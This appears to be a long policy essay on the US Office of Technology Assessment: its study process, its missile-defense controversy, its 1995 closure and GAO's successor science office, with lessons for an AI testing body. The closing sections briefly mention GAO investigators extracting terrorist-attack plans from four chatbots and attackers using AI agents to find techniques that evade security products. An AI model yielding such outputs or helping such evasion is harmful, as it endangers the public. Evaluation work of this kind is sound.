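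The equal split between the parties could stop one from outvoting the other, but it did not prevent patronage. Several board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*. In 1977 a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to monopolize OTA. Its second director, Russell Peterson, insisted on control over hiring and ended the placement of members' aides. He recalled that two powerful senators, one from each party, objected, and that one threatened to halve OTA's budget.

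Peterson had less success with the early-warning role that Daddario had wanted. He consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of long-range subjects, including water, food and population growth. Committee chairs on the board saw the list as competition for the studies they wanted done, and Peterson left in early 1979 after less than a year and a half. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests and stayed for 14 years. OTA therefore became more relevant to what Congress was already discussing, but somewhat less able to raise subjects that Congress had missed.

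### A study from request to release

In the late 1980s, a House committee that wanted to know, for example, why prescription drugs cost so much would send OTA a letter. OTA's staff would check whether they had the people to do the work and could provide something useful, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. OTA's *The Assessment Process* describes these checks and notes that most requests came from a committee's chair and its senior minority member together. The statute did not require this, but *The New Atlantis* reports that OTA insisted on the minority member's assent. Taking questions from committees was meant to make studies relevant. The minority member's support gave the studies some legitimacy with the party that did not control the committee, and made it harder for that party to complain later that its opponents had rigged the question.

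OTA staff usually also talked to other committees interested in the subject. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead with the study. This second check on legitimacy mattered because a chair and a senior minority member can agree with each other without representing their parties' views.

Next, OTA assembled a team. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five OTA staff members, looked at 18 reports and found that the average team had four people, including its director. About three-quarters of the teams combined natural and social scientists. Teams reviewed the literature, held workshops, wrote case studies and hired contractors for specific analyses. OTA built its credibility mainly through this work, which also affected the relevance of its reports. In the early years, contractors wrote many of the reports themselves, and congressional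 staff struggled to read them. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, told Statecraft in *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA's influence grew after its own staff took over the writing. OTA staff also produced one-page versions, known as "Senator-sized summaries".

Each major study had an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel for OTA's 1993 study of drug prices included economists, activists, drug company officials, liberals and conservatives. Panels met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. OTA did not ask the members to agree, and it kept full responsibility for the conclusions. A drug company official could, for example, point out that the team had misunderstood the cost of failed trials, but could not veto a finding about profits. This arrangement is close to the selectively permeable boundary that Cash and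 colleagues later described, except that the panel also commented on results.

The panel gave the opposing sides a hearing, which mostly served legitimacy but probably improved credibility too. People look hardest for mistakes in claims that hurt them, so a draft reviewed by both an activist and a manufacturer was likely to contain fewer mistakes. Panel members also did not have to sign the report, which helped because a panel that must reach consensus often settles for vague language, and any member can delay the report.

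OTA staff and outside experts then reviewed the full draft. After the director approved it, the board had to authorize its release. OTA sent approved reports to the committees that had requested them, and summaries to every member of Congress, before releasing the reports to the public. The board's approval showed members that senior figures in both parties had let the report through. But requiring approval also let the politicians on the board delay findings they disliked, and the statute allowed them to withhold some material from the public, so OTA's credibility depended partly on their restraint.

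The drug report took neither side in the argument over prices, but it noted that federal health laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in the drugs they helped discover. The NIH technology transfer office, which counted patents and licenses, probably had little reason to dwell on that gap.

### Options without recommendations

OTA's reports normally ended with a list of policy options and their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress. Blair said that OTA made no recommendations after its first assessment. This practice was supposed to protect OTA's legitimacy, because a party that disliked one option could find another in the same report. It also resembles the work of Pielke's honest broker.

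OTA's internal reviewers were surprised to find explicit or implicit recommendations in seven of their 18 reports. They also found that the statute did not forbid recommendations, although many of their colleagues believed it did. They thought the evidence in the text supported the advice in three of the reports. Most of the congressional staff they consulted thought recommendations were risky, but many accepted that when the evidence overwhelmingly favored one way of reaching a given goal, OTA should say so. That seems right to me only if someone else has chosen the goal.

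The policy options were often the weakest part of the reports. About eight of the 18 reports contained little or no analysis of what each option would cost or achieve. Project directors most often told the reviewers that they had developed their options by brainstorming with staff or by "sitting and thinking". Congressional staff were nearly unanimous that a list of unanalyzed options was not worth having. OTA's managers had picked these reports as examples of good policy analysis, so the average report may well have been worse. An advisory body that recommends nothing can still be a poor honest broker if it doesn't analyze its options, because legislators can't compare them without knowing their consequences.

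### Money, staff and time

OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. Its funding rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). That is roughly a fourfold increase after adjusting for inflation. Most of the 18 studies in the internal review cost between $300,000 and $600,000.

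From fiscal year 1985, Congress capped the staff at 143. OTA's own account puts the staff at about 200, and CRS suggests that official counts from 1992 may have included contractors. The small permanent staff relied on many outsiders. Estimates of how many took part each year range from 1,500 in a busy year to nearly 5,000, perhaps because people counted workshop participants and reviewers differently.

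Full assessments commonly took 18 to 24 months, and the 18 assessments in the internal review averaged 26 months. A Congress lasts only two years, so control of a committee could change before it received the report. Some studies were much faster. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months, and one person finished *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* in 15 months. Experienced directors who already knew something about the subject ran both projects. The reviewers noted that faster studies might need smaller panels and paid reviewers, so some of the usual delay came from consulting so many people.

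### Influence on legislation

The best-documented case concerns the polygraph, or lie detector. In early 1983 the Reagan administration was planning to use polygraph tests much more widely to screen federal employees with access to secrets. In February the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether the tests worked. Jack Brooks, whose amendment had kept the president's appointees off OTA's board, chaired the committee, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton, joined the request.

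OTA's staff reviewed the existing research and ran no experiments. In November 1983 they published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* as a technical memorandum, a shorter format than a full assessment. It covered only scientific validity, not privacy, ethics or constitutional law. The staff found that polygraphs detected deception better than chance in criminal investigations, though with significant error rates, and that the research did not support using them to screen employees.

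In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of polygraph tests. The New Atlantis says that Congress acted "in no small part" on OTA's findings. The findings fit the law, and the Supreme Court has cited the study. But the law came five years after the study, and the objections to polygraphs that OTA had set aside could have persuaded many members regardless of the scientific evidence. The law also exempted government employers, whose plans had prompted the study. OTA may have supplied the evidence for a restriction that Congress was willing to impose on private companies but not on the government.

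In a 1994 study, OTA examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. OTA's analysts thought that the upgrade was sound but that the agency had not worked out how the computers would improve its service. The New Atlantis reports that Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars, many times OTA's annual budget. OTA's share of the credit is uncertain, because GAO had already found problems with the plan and Congress might have cut it anyway.

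In the late 1980s, after OTA published its initial assessment for the Clean Air Act, committee staff from both sides kept returning to its analysts with questions, such as how a particular provision would affect a given state. Blair recalled that Senator Ted Stevens called this the "shared staff" feature of OTA. If both sides work from the same estimates, they can argue about who should pay instead of whose model is right. This suggests that a long report can be worth writing partly because it trains people who can then answer short questions quickly. But the evidence is a former OTA manager's memory, and it shows only that staff used the analysis, not that the analysis changed the law.

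Much of the other testimony comes from people close to OTA. Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, said in *In Memoriam* (1995), his tribute on its closing, that supporters and opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement had both cited its reports. This is good evidence that both sides considered the reports credible, or at least expected other people to. The evidence that the reports influenced either side is weaker, since each may have cited only passages that supported its existing position. The internal reviewers found several laws that resembled OTA reports from about five years earlier. This suggests that a late report can still be useful, but many other things also had time to affect the laws.

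### What an AI testing body could not copy

The clearest difference is that OTA was barred from running laboratories. It could assess the polygraph without one because other people had already run the experiments, but no such literature exists for an AI model released three days ago. If Congress had asked an office like OTA about the Fable 5 bypass in June 2026, its staff would have had to hire someone to test the model or ask the Commerce Department's testers for their results. The statute would have entitled them to those results, but Congress would then have been relying on the executive branch again, which it had created OTA to avoid.

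A body that runs its own tests needs computing power, specialized staff and access to models, so it depends on more people than OTA did. OTA's legal right to information covered federal agencies, but companies hold most of the evidence about advanced AI. The board's subpoena power covered more than agencies, but OTA never used it. Blair explained that board members who chaired powerful committees could usually get agencies to cooperate, and could issue a subpoena through those committees if necessary. A private evaluator has no equivalent power, and even a subpoena for a company's documents might not give testers several weeks with an unreleased model and help from the engineers who built it.

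OTA's timetable would be too slow for testing individual AI models, because a 24-month study could describe a product that nobody had used for a year. The full process would better suit questions that change more slowly, such as who should be liable when an AI system causes harm.

OTA's openness would also be difficult to copy. It could usually show a draft to industry, activists and independent scientists, and then publish it, though it did some secret work, and the classified version of its 1988 report on missile defense ran to about 900 pages. AI testers who find a new way to get attack code out of a model can't safely circulate or publish their findings like this, and a panel with members from rival developers might expose one company's secrets to another. Testers could still consult such a panel, before anyone sees the model, about which dangers to test for and what would count as a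 serious result.

A testing center inside the executive branch could not have a board like OTA's, because members of Congress can't run an executive agency and the officials who do run it serve the president. The center could have a bipartisan advisory committee, but the committee would lack the OTA board's powers to hire and fire the director, approve studies and authorize their release. It could complain about a biased report but could not stop the center's political superiors from ordering one.

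## Why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

OTA's managers hoped that a bipartisan board and lists of options would keep either party from wanting to close the office. It lasted about twenty years despite its critics. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed it, even though the congressman in charge of the bill told the House that OTA had done a good job.

### The missile-defense dispute

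OTA hurt its standing with Republicans most through its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. When Reagan announced the plan in March 1983, OTA's managers expected Congress to ask whether it could work, so they hired Ashton Carter, a physicist, former OTA employee and future secretary of defense, to study space-based defenses. In November, when Carter was about half finished, Senators Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, and Larry Pressler, a Republican, asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing in April 1984.

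Carter examined defenses that would use lasers and other directed-energy beams to destroy missiles. He concluded that such a defense had almost no prospect of succeeding, and that neither the public nor the government should count on it. The poor odds were a technical finding, but OTA normally left Congress to decide what national policy should rest on.

*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), written by a critic of OTA for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the fullest account of how OTA handled the study. OTA published Carter's work as a background paper, a format that did not need the board's approval, and Carter worked without the usual advisory panel. The study cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that OTA's director, John Gibbons, could spend on his own authority. Board members received copies on a Monday, Pressler released the paper on Tuesday, and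 Gibbons read large parts of it aloud at the hearing on Wednesday. Many commentators mistook one contractor's analysis for OTA's official verdict. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions".

The first of Warner's two charges was political bias. He wrote that at least one OTA division had put discrediting SDI ahead of objective analysis. Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defense for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI. OTA had also held a workshop on arms control in space that January under McGeorge Bundy, who had called Reagan's speech "one of the most irresponsible and destructive utterances" by a president in the nuclear age. Warner counted at least nine public critics of SDI among the other participants and only one clear supporter.

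The second charge was that OTA had disclosed sensitive information. Carter and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's international security program, held high security clearances, and Carter had spent three days at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an X-ray laser. The two men showed a draft to an Army official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the Pentagon's SDI office. By Warner's account, they never asked the SDI office to clear the paper and apparently never consulted the Energy Department. A scientist at the laboratory complained to Senator Ted Stevens that the paper revealed unpublished ideas.

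Nobody proved this charge. Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI said it needed a request from OTA's board or from one of the agencies involved. The Pentagon was reluctant to make one because, Warner explained, it would have had to say publicly which passages were sensitive and admit that its own offices had been careless. OTA and the Pentagon instead began drafting a standard clearance procedure for future papers.

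Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), they commended it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defense. Experts from the SDI office and from Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, questioned the paper's accuracy. An outsider had little basis for judging who was right, because OTA had chosen the three analysts and the paper had criticized the SDI office.

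Heritage was not neutral either. That February it had published a paper called *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival*. A Republican senator had helped request Carter's paper and then released it himself, which is hard to reconcile with a Democratic plot. Warner's complaints about procedure are more convincing than his claims about motive. OTA had let one contractor with known ties to SDI's opponents answer one of the most divisive technical questions of the decade, in a format that skipped the panel and the board. OTA's own advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied. Warner still thought OTA's quality control was generally about as careful as that of Congress's other agencies.

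An AI testing center could easily make the same mistake. If a committee wants to know before next week's hearing whether a new model can design a weapon, the center could answer fastest by publishing one expert's view under its own name. It would then have to defend that view as if it had gone through a full review.

OTA published a full assessment of missile defense in 1985. It was more thorough and more equivocal than its first report, but it still offered SDI's supporters little hope. In a third report, in 1988, OTA concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats used the report to argue for scaling the program back. That April, Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, told the Senate that OTA was "obsessed" with proving SDI wrongheaded and dangerous, and called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

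Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, spoke for OTA's defenders in 2016 when he said it had been pretty clear to OTA that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". This defended OTA's credibility, but Helms was also attacking its legitimacy. A correct finding doesn't settle that second dispute, because people who badly want a conclusion may still be right.

The dispute did not lead Congress to cut OTA's funding at the time. Republicans controlled the Senate until January 1987, yet OTA's budget kept growing and peaked in 1992, adjusted for inflation. But Democrats held the House throughout this period, so Republicans who wanted to close OTA could not have done so alone.

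### From the 1994 election to the closure

In 1993 Gibbons left to become President Clinton's science adviser, and Roger Herdman, a physician who had led OTA's health division, replaced him. Herdman told The New Atlantis that board members had warned him to expect budget pressure and demands for faster reports. He cut the number of managers and reorganized the programs. The same year, a few House conservatives tried and failed to end OTA's funding.

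In November 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. They soon reduced House committee staffs by a third, and Senate Republicans proposed eliminating OTA. OTA still had its board, chaired by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican. Two other members, George Brown, a California Democrat, and Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, spoke for OTA when the House debated its elimination in June 1995.

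A subcommittee under Ron Packard, a California Republican, wrote the House bill for Congress's own budget. According to the Congressional Record (1995), the bill cut spending by $155 million, or about 8%. It ended OTA, the Joint Committee on Printing, and the office that supplied constituents with flags flown over the Capitol. The committee's report suggested that CRS or what was then called the General Accounting Office (GAO) could take over any OTA functions worth keeping, with help from universities and the National Academy of Sciences.

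On June 21, 1995, Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, proposed restoring OTA with $18.6 million. Houghton offered a substitute to give CRS $15 million to carry on OTA's work and take about $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress. The House voted 228 to 201 to replace Fazio's text with Houghton's. It then had to vote on whether to add the amended text to the bill, and Houghton's side lost 213 to 214, as the Congressional Record for that day shows.

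Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), in the American Institute of Physics' newsletter FYI, describes the uproar that followed. The next day the majority leader, Dick Armey, insisted that the vote had been proper but admitted that many of Houghton's Republican supporters felt their victory had been taken from them. The leaders agreed to cancel the result and vote again. Packard told members that Speaker Newt Gingrich "very strongly" opposed the amendment, but it passed 220 to 204, with about 30 Republicans in favor.

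In 1995, the House adopted an amendment moving the functions of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Senate Appropriations Committee said so in its report that year, and the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) confirms it. CRS's history, published in 2020, states instead that the amendment "was not passed". CRS may have relied on the result of the first vote, which the House threw out the next day.

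The Senate committee rejected the transfer Houghton had won because it thought merging the two organizations would harm CRS. On July 20 Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to save OTA on the Senate floor, but senators voted 54 to 45 to set his amendment aside. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close OTA, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported. Packard had said in June that he would fight to shut OTA down in these negotiations. Members can only accept or reject a negotiated bill as a whole, and they rarely reject one.

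The agreed bill set aside about $6.1 million for the shutdown, including severance pay, according to the Congressional Record (1995) of September 6. CRS gives a figure of $3.6 million for OTA's final year. OTA closed on September 29. Four days later Clinton vetoed the bill because he objected to Congress funding itself before it had dealt with other business. He signed an identical bill in November. Houghton said that committees would still receive more than 30 reports after the closure because the staff had kept working to the end.

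Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the Technology Assessment Act, so it could bring OTA back by funding it again and appointing a new board.

### Testing the explanations

Complaints of bias predated SDI. In his 1980 book *Fat City*, the reporter Donald Lambro wrote that OTA's studies concentrated on subjects that interested Senator Edward Kennedy and always agreed with his views. He also called them duplicative, frequently shoddy and often ignored. Kennedy did have unusual influence over OTA in its early years. But the book appeared after Russell Peterson's hiring reforms and shortly after Gibbons became director.

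Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Republicans were bound to suspect OTA of serving Democrats, who dominated Congress for nearly all of the agency's existence. OTA could not have changed that. Committee chairs also requested most of its studies, and every House chair before 1995 was a Democrat, so its choice of subjects probably leaned toward Democratic interests, even if its findings did not.

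In the June debate, Packard did not accuse OTA of bias and said its "good, solid professionals" could do the same work elsewhere. *The New Atlantis* reports that many leading Republicans thought OTA too liberal but rarely admitted it in public. This may well be true, and it would explain why the leadership fought so hard over so little money, but outsiders can't easily confirm a motive that people kept to themselves. Distrust of OTA was also far from universal among conservatives. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative from Illinois, backed Houghton's plan because it would cut the budget by 32% and eliminate 50 of 190 jobs without losing "an objective, scholarly source of information".

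The critics were right that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who became chairman of the House Science Committee in 1995, later wrote that its reports too often came well after Congress had made its decisions. He said late reports might have intellectual value but did not help Congress do its job. Julie Gorte, a former OTA staff member, replied that OTA worked on slow-building "termites in the basement" problems and left urgent ones to others.

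OTA could be quicker when the question was narrow. In September 1994, Oxley asked it what it would cost telephone companies to keep their new networks open to legal wiretaps, because the industry and the FBI had widely different estimates. He had preliminary results by the following June and expected the final report in July.

OTA's slowness is a poor explanation for the timing of its closure, since it had been slow throughout the 1980s while its budget grew. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with the House committee's suggestion that the National Academy of Sciences could fill the gap, because the Academy and its sister bodies regularly took longer than OTA, according to *The New Atlantis*.

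Packard mainly argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. CRS had a science division and GAO had scientific staff, so he saw no reason to pay a third agency for the same kind of report. The complaint came from both parties. Senator Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat, said in 1979 that colleagues kept telling him OTA repeated other agencies' studies, and that he had begun to doubt the need for it. OTA's work had also spread well beyond technology. In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1995), an opponent said that a report on estimates of national health spending had very little to do with technology assessment.

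Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, answered that each agency had its own job. GAO employed auditors and accountants, CRS was busy with members' requests, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) analyzed budgets. He expected all of them to face cuts, extra work or both, which would leave them little time or money for the kind of study OTA did. The House bill was consistent with his expectation of tighter budgets, since it cut GAO's funding by 15% and kept funding for the other two level.

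The Senate committee also unintentionally weakened the argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. It refused to merge OTA into CRS on the grounds that their purposes, methods and management were "quite different", which suggests that CRS was not already doing OTA's work. The fairest conclusion is that the agencies' subjects overlapped, but nobody else brought opposing interests together for a long study and then analyzed the options.

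But one of Packard's complaints was that OTA had refused to study the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas on which the government lost billions of dollars. If an OTA study could have prevented that loss, the savings would have paid for OTA many times over.

Gingrich thought members of Congress should talk to scientists themselves. His spokesman later asked, "Why would you put a filter between you and a scientist?" But the answer a congressman got about SDI in 1984 would have depended on which physicist he called. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, warned that without OTA, members would be more vulnerable to special interests that brought their own data.

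The explanation that fits the timing best is that closing OTA was a symbolic cut. OTA cost about 1% of Congress's own budget, so closing it hardly changed federal spending. Fazio pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its limit, more than OTA's entire budget. But Packard told members that the vote would show whether they had "a serious commitment to downsizing our own agencies". Heritage took a similar view, according to R Street's *Fact Sheet*. It thought OTA did "good work and useful work", but that killing it would make it much easier to eliminate other parts of the government. On this reasoning, the quality of OTA's work hardly mattered, and giving up a useful agency might even have looked like better proof of sincerity than giving up a useless one.

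Symbolism does not fully explain the closure, though. Houghton's plan would have let Republicans announce that they had abolished an agency and cut its cost by a third, but their leaders still opposed it. They may have wanted a more complete closure, or distrust of OTA may have played a part after all.

Congress picked OTA rather than another small agency partly because OTA had a narrow constituency. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and the chairs who had requested its House studies lost their positions in January 1995. Ordinary members could in practice ask for a briefing or a background paper, as Warner noted, but the many members who arrived after the 1992 and 1994 elections barely knew that OTA existed. Most of those who defended OTA in June sat on its board or had used its work on a committee.

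Houghton's need to find $15 million made this weakness worse. He took the money from the Library of Congress, so the Librarian, James Billington, telephoned Packard twice within a day to urge a vote against the plan. Packard could then tell members that saving OTA would eliminate 306 jobs at the Library and a quarter of its cataloging. Fazio replied that negotiators could restore the money later, but OTA's defenders still had to compete with an institution that had many more supporters.

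The 220 votes for Houghton's plan show that sympathy for OTA extended well beyond its regular clients. But most of those votes came from Democrats, who no longer controlled the committees or the negotiations with the Senate, so few of OTA's supporters were in a position to insist on keeping it.

### Why neutrality did not save OTA

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, published in 1996 shortly after the closure, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA's neutrality was a strategy for surviving in Congress. His explanation differs from the common one, that experts are neutral because of professional ethics. Experts who work for a president answer to one person, so it benefits them to be loyal and avoid being inconvenient. Congress has two parties and dozens of committees, and a member whom an agency offends this year may control its budget next year. An agency that serves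 many committees with opposed interests is therefore safest if it avoids taking sides.

OTA's history fits Bimber's theory fairly well. The Kennedy affair nearly destroyed the agency in the 1970s, and its reputation recovered once it served committees in general. By Houghton's count, OTA worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. The SDI paper did so much damage partly because it departed from the strategy. The theory doesn't assume that OTA's staff had no political opinions, only that they had good reasons to keep them out of the reports.

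Having to serve both parties did not protect OTA when the majority in Congress changed, even if it kept the agency neutral. Bimber's comparison of OTA with CBO, CRS and GAO helps explain why. Those three agencies also had to serve both parties, but each gave members something they would have missed almost immediately.

Republicans could pass bills without OTA, but they needed CBO to carry out a law of their own that Congress had passed earlier in 1995. The law let members object to bills imposing costs of $50 million or more on states and local governments, and CBO's estimates determined whether such an objection was in order. Right after the House voted on OTA on June 22, William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican who had just supported Houghton, proposed moving $1.1 million from the Library's folklife center to CBO for this work. Fazio opposed taking the money from the center, but he thought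 CBO needed even more, at least $2.5 million.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) had the most users. Any member could ask it a question, and by 2004 it was answering about half a million questions a year. A CRS employee who had also worked at OTA told *The New Atlantis* that people at CRS used to call anything that took two weeks a "major project". A new member who had never heard of OTA might have relied on CRS since the first week in office.

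GAO examined how the executive branch spent its money, and Packard praised it for finding "waste, fraud, and abuse". That work was clearly useful to a majority that wanted to shrink the government. Congress still cut GAO's budget by far more than OTA's entire budget, but GAO was large enough to keep working.

OTA's usefulness was hard to see. Bimber wrote that it rarely swung votes visibly and mostly helped committees frame issues in obscure fields. Its lists of options also gave nobody a clear victory. One leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that members needed "clear strategic advice" instead. Members who find a report fair have less reason to attack its writers, but they may have no particular reason to defend them. This seems to be what happened in June 1995, when even Packard had kind words for OTA.

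OTA's closure shows that being respected and mostly neutral doesn't guarantee an agency's survival. It doesn't show that neutrality was useless, because OTA lasted more than twenty years and a more partisan office might have closed much sooner. A single case also can't separate the causes, since the distrust over SDI, the late reports, the small circle of users and the promise to cut Congress's budget were all present at once, and perhaps none would have been enough alone. Comparing OTA with the other three agencies helps, but CRS and GAO were much larger, which may partly explain why they survived. Neither size nor age explains CBO's survival, since it was close to OTA in size and two years younger.

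The result was also less certain than it looks in hindsight. The House reversed a one-vote defeat overnight. If five of the 54 senators who set aside Hollings's amendment had voted the other way, the negotiators would have found it much harder to close OTA.

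## Successors to the Office of Technology Assessment

When the House Appropriations Committee proposed closing OTA, it said other bodies could take over any work worth keeping. Congress first turned to the National Academies and later built up a team inside GAO. Members have meanwhile kept trying to reopen OTA. Britain and Germany still have the parliamentary offices they set up while OTA existed.

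### The National Academies

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863. The charter requires it to investigate any scientific question that a government department asks, and the government covers its expenses but pays no fee. The Academy and its sister bodies, together called the National Academies, are private nonprofits. Congress can order a study by law, but a federal agency usually commissions and pays for it. The Academies then appoint a committee of volunteer experts, who must agree on a report, and outside reviewers check the draft. Unlike OTA, the Academies normally make recommendations.

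The Academies' reports have high credibility because agreement among experts who started out with different views is strong evidence. But a committee that must agree may avoid a question that divides it, and that could be the question Congress most needs answered. No member of Congress approves the experts or the release of the report, so neither party has much stake in defending the report. The Academies also tended to take even longer than OTA. On AI, they would often have to choose between experts who work with the developers and experts who have not seen the newest systems.

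Congress asked the Academies for more studies after OTA closed, but requests soon fell back to their earlier level, according to an analysis by former OTA assistant director Peter Blair that the Congressional Research Service cites.

### GAO's science office

In 2001, House and Senate negotiators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment and report by June 15, 2002. They did not choose a subject. Three senators asked for a study of border control, six House members wrote in support of the trial, and GAO chose biometrics, the technologies that identify people by features such as fingerprints or faces. GAO followed its regular audit procedures and had the National Academies convene two meetings, where 35 outside experts advised GAO on the technology and on privacy and civil liberties. GAO published the report in November 2002, five months late, but the assessment took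 less time than most of OTA's.

Congress liked this work but was reluctant to pay for much of it. In 2004, bills to give GAO a permanent assessment program at $2 million a year never got out of committee, and the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a center. A Senate committee also told GAO to undertake only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. That rule protected GAO from accusations of partisanship but made studies harder to start. From 2002 to early 2020, GAO published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year.

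GAO expanded its technology assessment work in January 2019, after Congress encouraged it to create a "more prominent office". The new Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) began with 49 staff and has since grown to more than 100, according to Transformer. In September 2025, GAO said it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019 (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). GAO also writes two-page "Spotlights" on new technologies and advises members' staff directly. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes hiring more AI experts (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

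GAO's recent assessment *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to break into devices with weak passwords. In another case, from June, attackers set AI agents to collect new techniques from security research, try them against security products and report which ones escaped detection. GAO concluded that AI has made attacks faster and more precise. It found that AI has also improved defenses, but that defenders struggle to test their AI tools and lack data and guidance on using them. It offered policy options, such as expanding the environments in which people can test these tools, and left the choice to Congress.

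GAO took both cases from industry reports and did not investigate the attacks itself. This is reasonable for a survey, and a legislator new to the subject would learn a lot from the result. But many such reports come from security companies, which have products to sell. A survey of published incidents also could not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, which depended on what one model could do that others could not.

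### What auditors add and leave out

An audit compares what an agency did with what a law or standard required. Auditors usually let the agency comment on a draft, and they document their evidence so a critic can trace a disputed figure to its source. GAO also has a legal right to federal records.

GAO can also run tests, which OTA could not. It has a laboratory for evaluating the security of computers and networks. An AI advisory body needs to be able to check whether a safeguard works by trying to get past it. This method is familiar to auditors, and GAO's investigators used it to get plans for terrorist attacks out of four chatbots.

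Auditing is a poorer preparation for questions about the future, because auditors have no standard to compare the future with. An auditor can establish whether an agency followed its rules for buying AI software, but not whether Congress should worry more about fraud or bioweapons in five years. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, warned in 1995 that GAO had the staff and traditions of an audit unit, and said that only 4% of its staff had doctorates, against 58% at OTA. Grassley was defending his own agency, and GAO has hired many scientists since. But in 2019 two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, similarly questioned whether GAO's culture could adapt to ethical questions and to horizon scanning, which means looking for technologies that may matter later. GAO has since started an annual series on emerging technologies, which answers part of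 the criticism.

GAO also has no equivalent of OTA's board. Its head, the Comptroller General, approves its work and serves a 15-year term, which protects the position well from a change of majority. But the president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, and the House had kept that kind of influence out of OTA's board. In July 2025, Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, proposed an amendment to have the legislative branch choose the Comptroller General. She withdrew it after a debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2025).

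### An office without a statute

No law gives GAO the job of technology assessment. Congress has instead put its instructions in the reports that accompany its annual spending bills. These instructions are not law, but agencies nearly always follow them because the committees that write them also control the agencies' money. The reports for fiscal years 2011 to 2014 and 2018 did not mention technology assessment.

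GAO kept the program going through those years, so the missing instructions did little obvious harm. But without them, the program depends heavily on the Comptroller General. A Comptroller General who thought GAO should stick to auditing could let the science office shrink without breaking any law.

However, a statute would not protect the office from the people who set its budget. OTA has no staff even though its statute is still in force, and STAA is staffed without one.

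In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to approve a bill that would have cut GAO's funding by 49%, from $811.9 million to $415.4 million. Members had first voted 33 to 27 against giving GAO the $934 million it requested. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, wrote that under the bill GAO would lose 63% of its staff, stop all its technical assistance to Congress and invest less in science and technology.

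Democrats on the subcommittee blamed the cut on White House anger at GAO for investigating whether the administration could withhold money that Congress had approved, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. The accusation came from opponents, but it is supported by another clause in the bill, which would have required both chambers to pass a resolution before GAO could sue over withheld money. That clause would have saved almost nothing, so the committee evidently had some objection to GAO's work on withheld funds. OTA's critics complained about OTA's own reports, whereas GAO's scientists could have lost their jobs over a dispute between the president and GAO's auditors that did not concern the scientists' work.

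The cut never took effect. In July, the Senate's committee voted 26 to 1 for a bill that gave GAO $812 million, about the same as before. The final text in November also maintained GAO's funding, according to Roll Call's *GAO, Library of Congress avoid cuts in Legislative Branch bill* (2025). The bill became law on November 12 as part of the deal that ended a government shutdown.

House Republicans tried again the next year. In May 2026 the House committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 and again rejected extra money for GAO, by 33 votes to 27, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The *Legislative Branch* summary from House Appropriations Committee Democrats says the bill would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. By the end of July the Senate committee had not taken up its own version.

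### Attempts to bring OTA back

OTA's supporters began trying to restore its budget soon after it closed. They came closest in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for OTA, but the final act left the money out. That was far less than OTA's last full budget, which Transformer puts at about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who co-wrote a 2018 proposal to revive OTA, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

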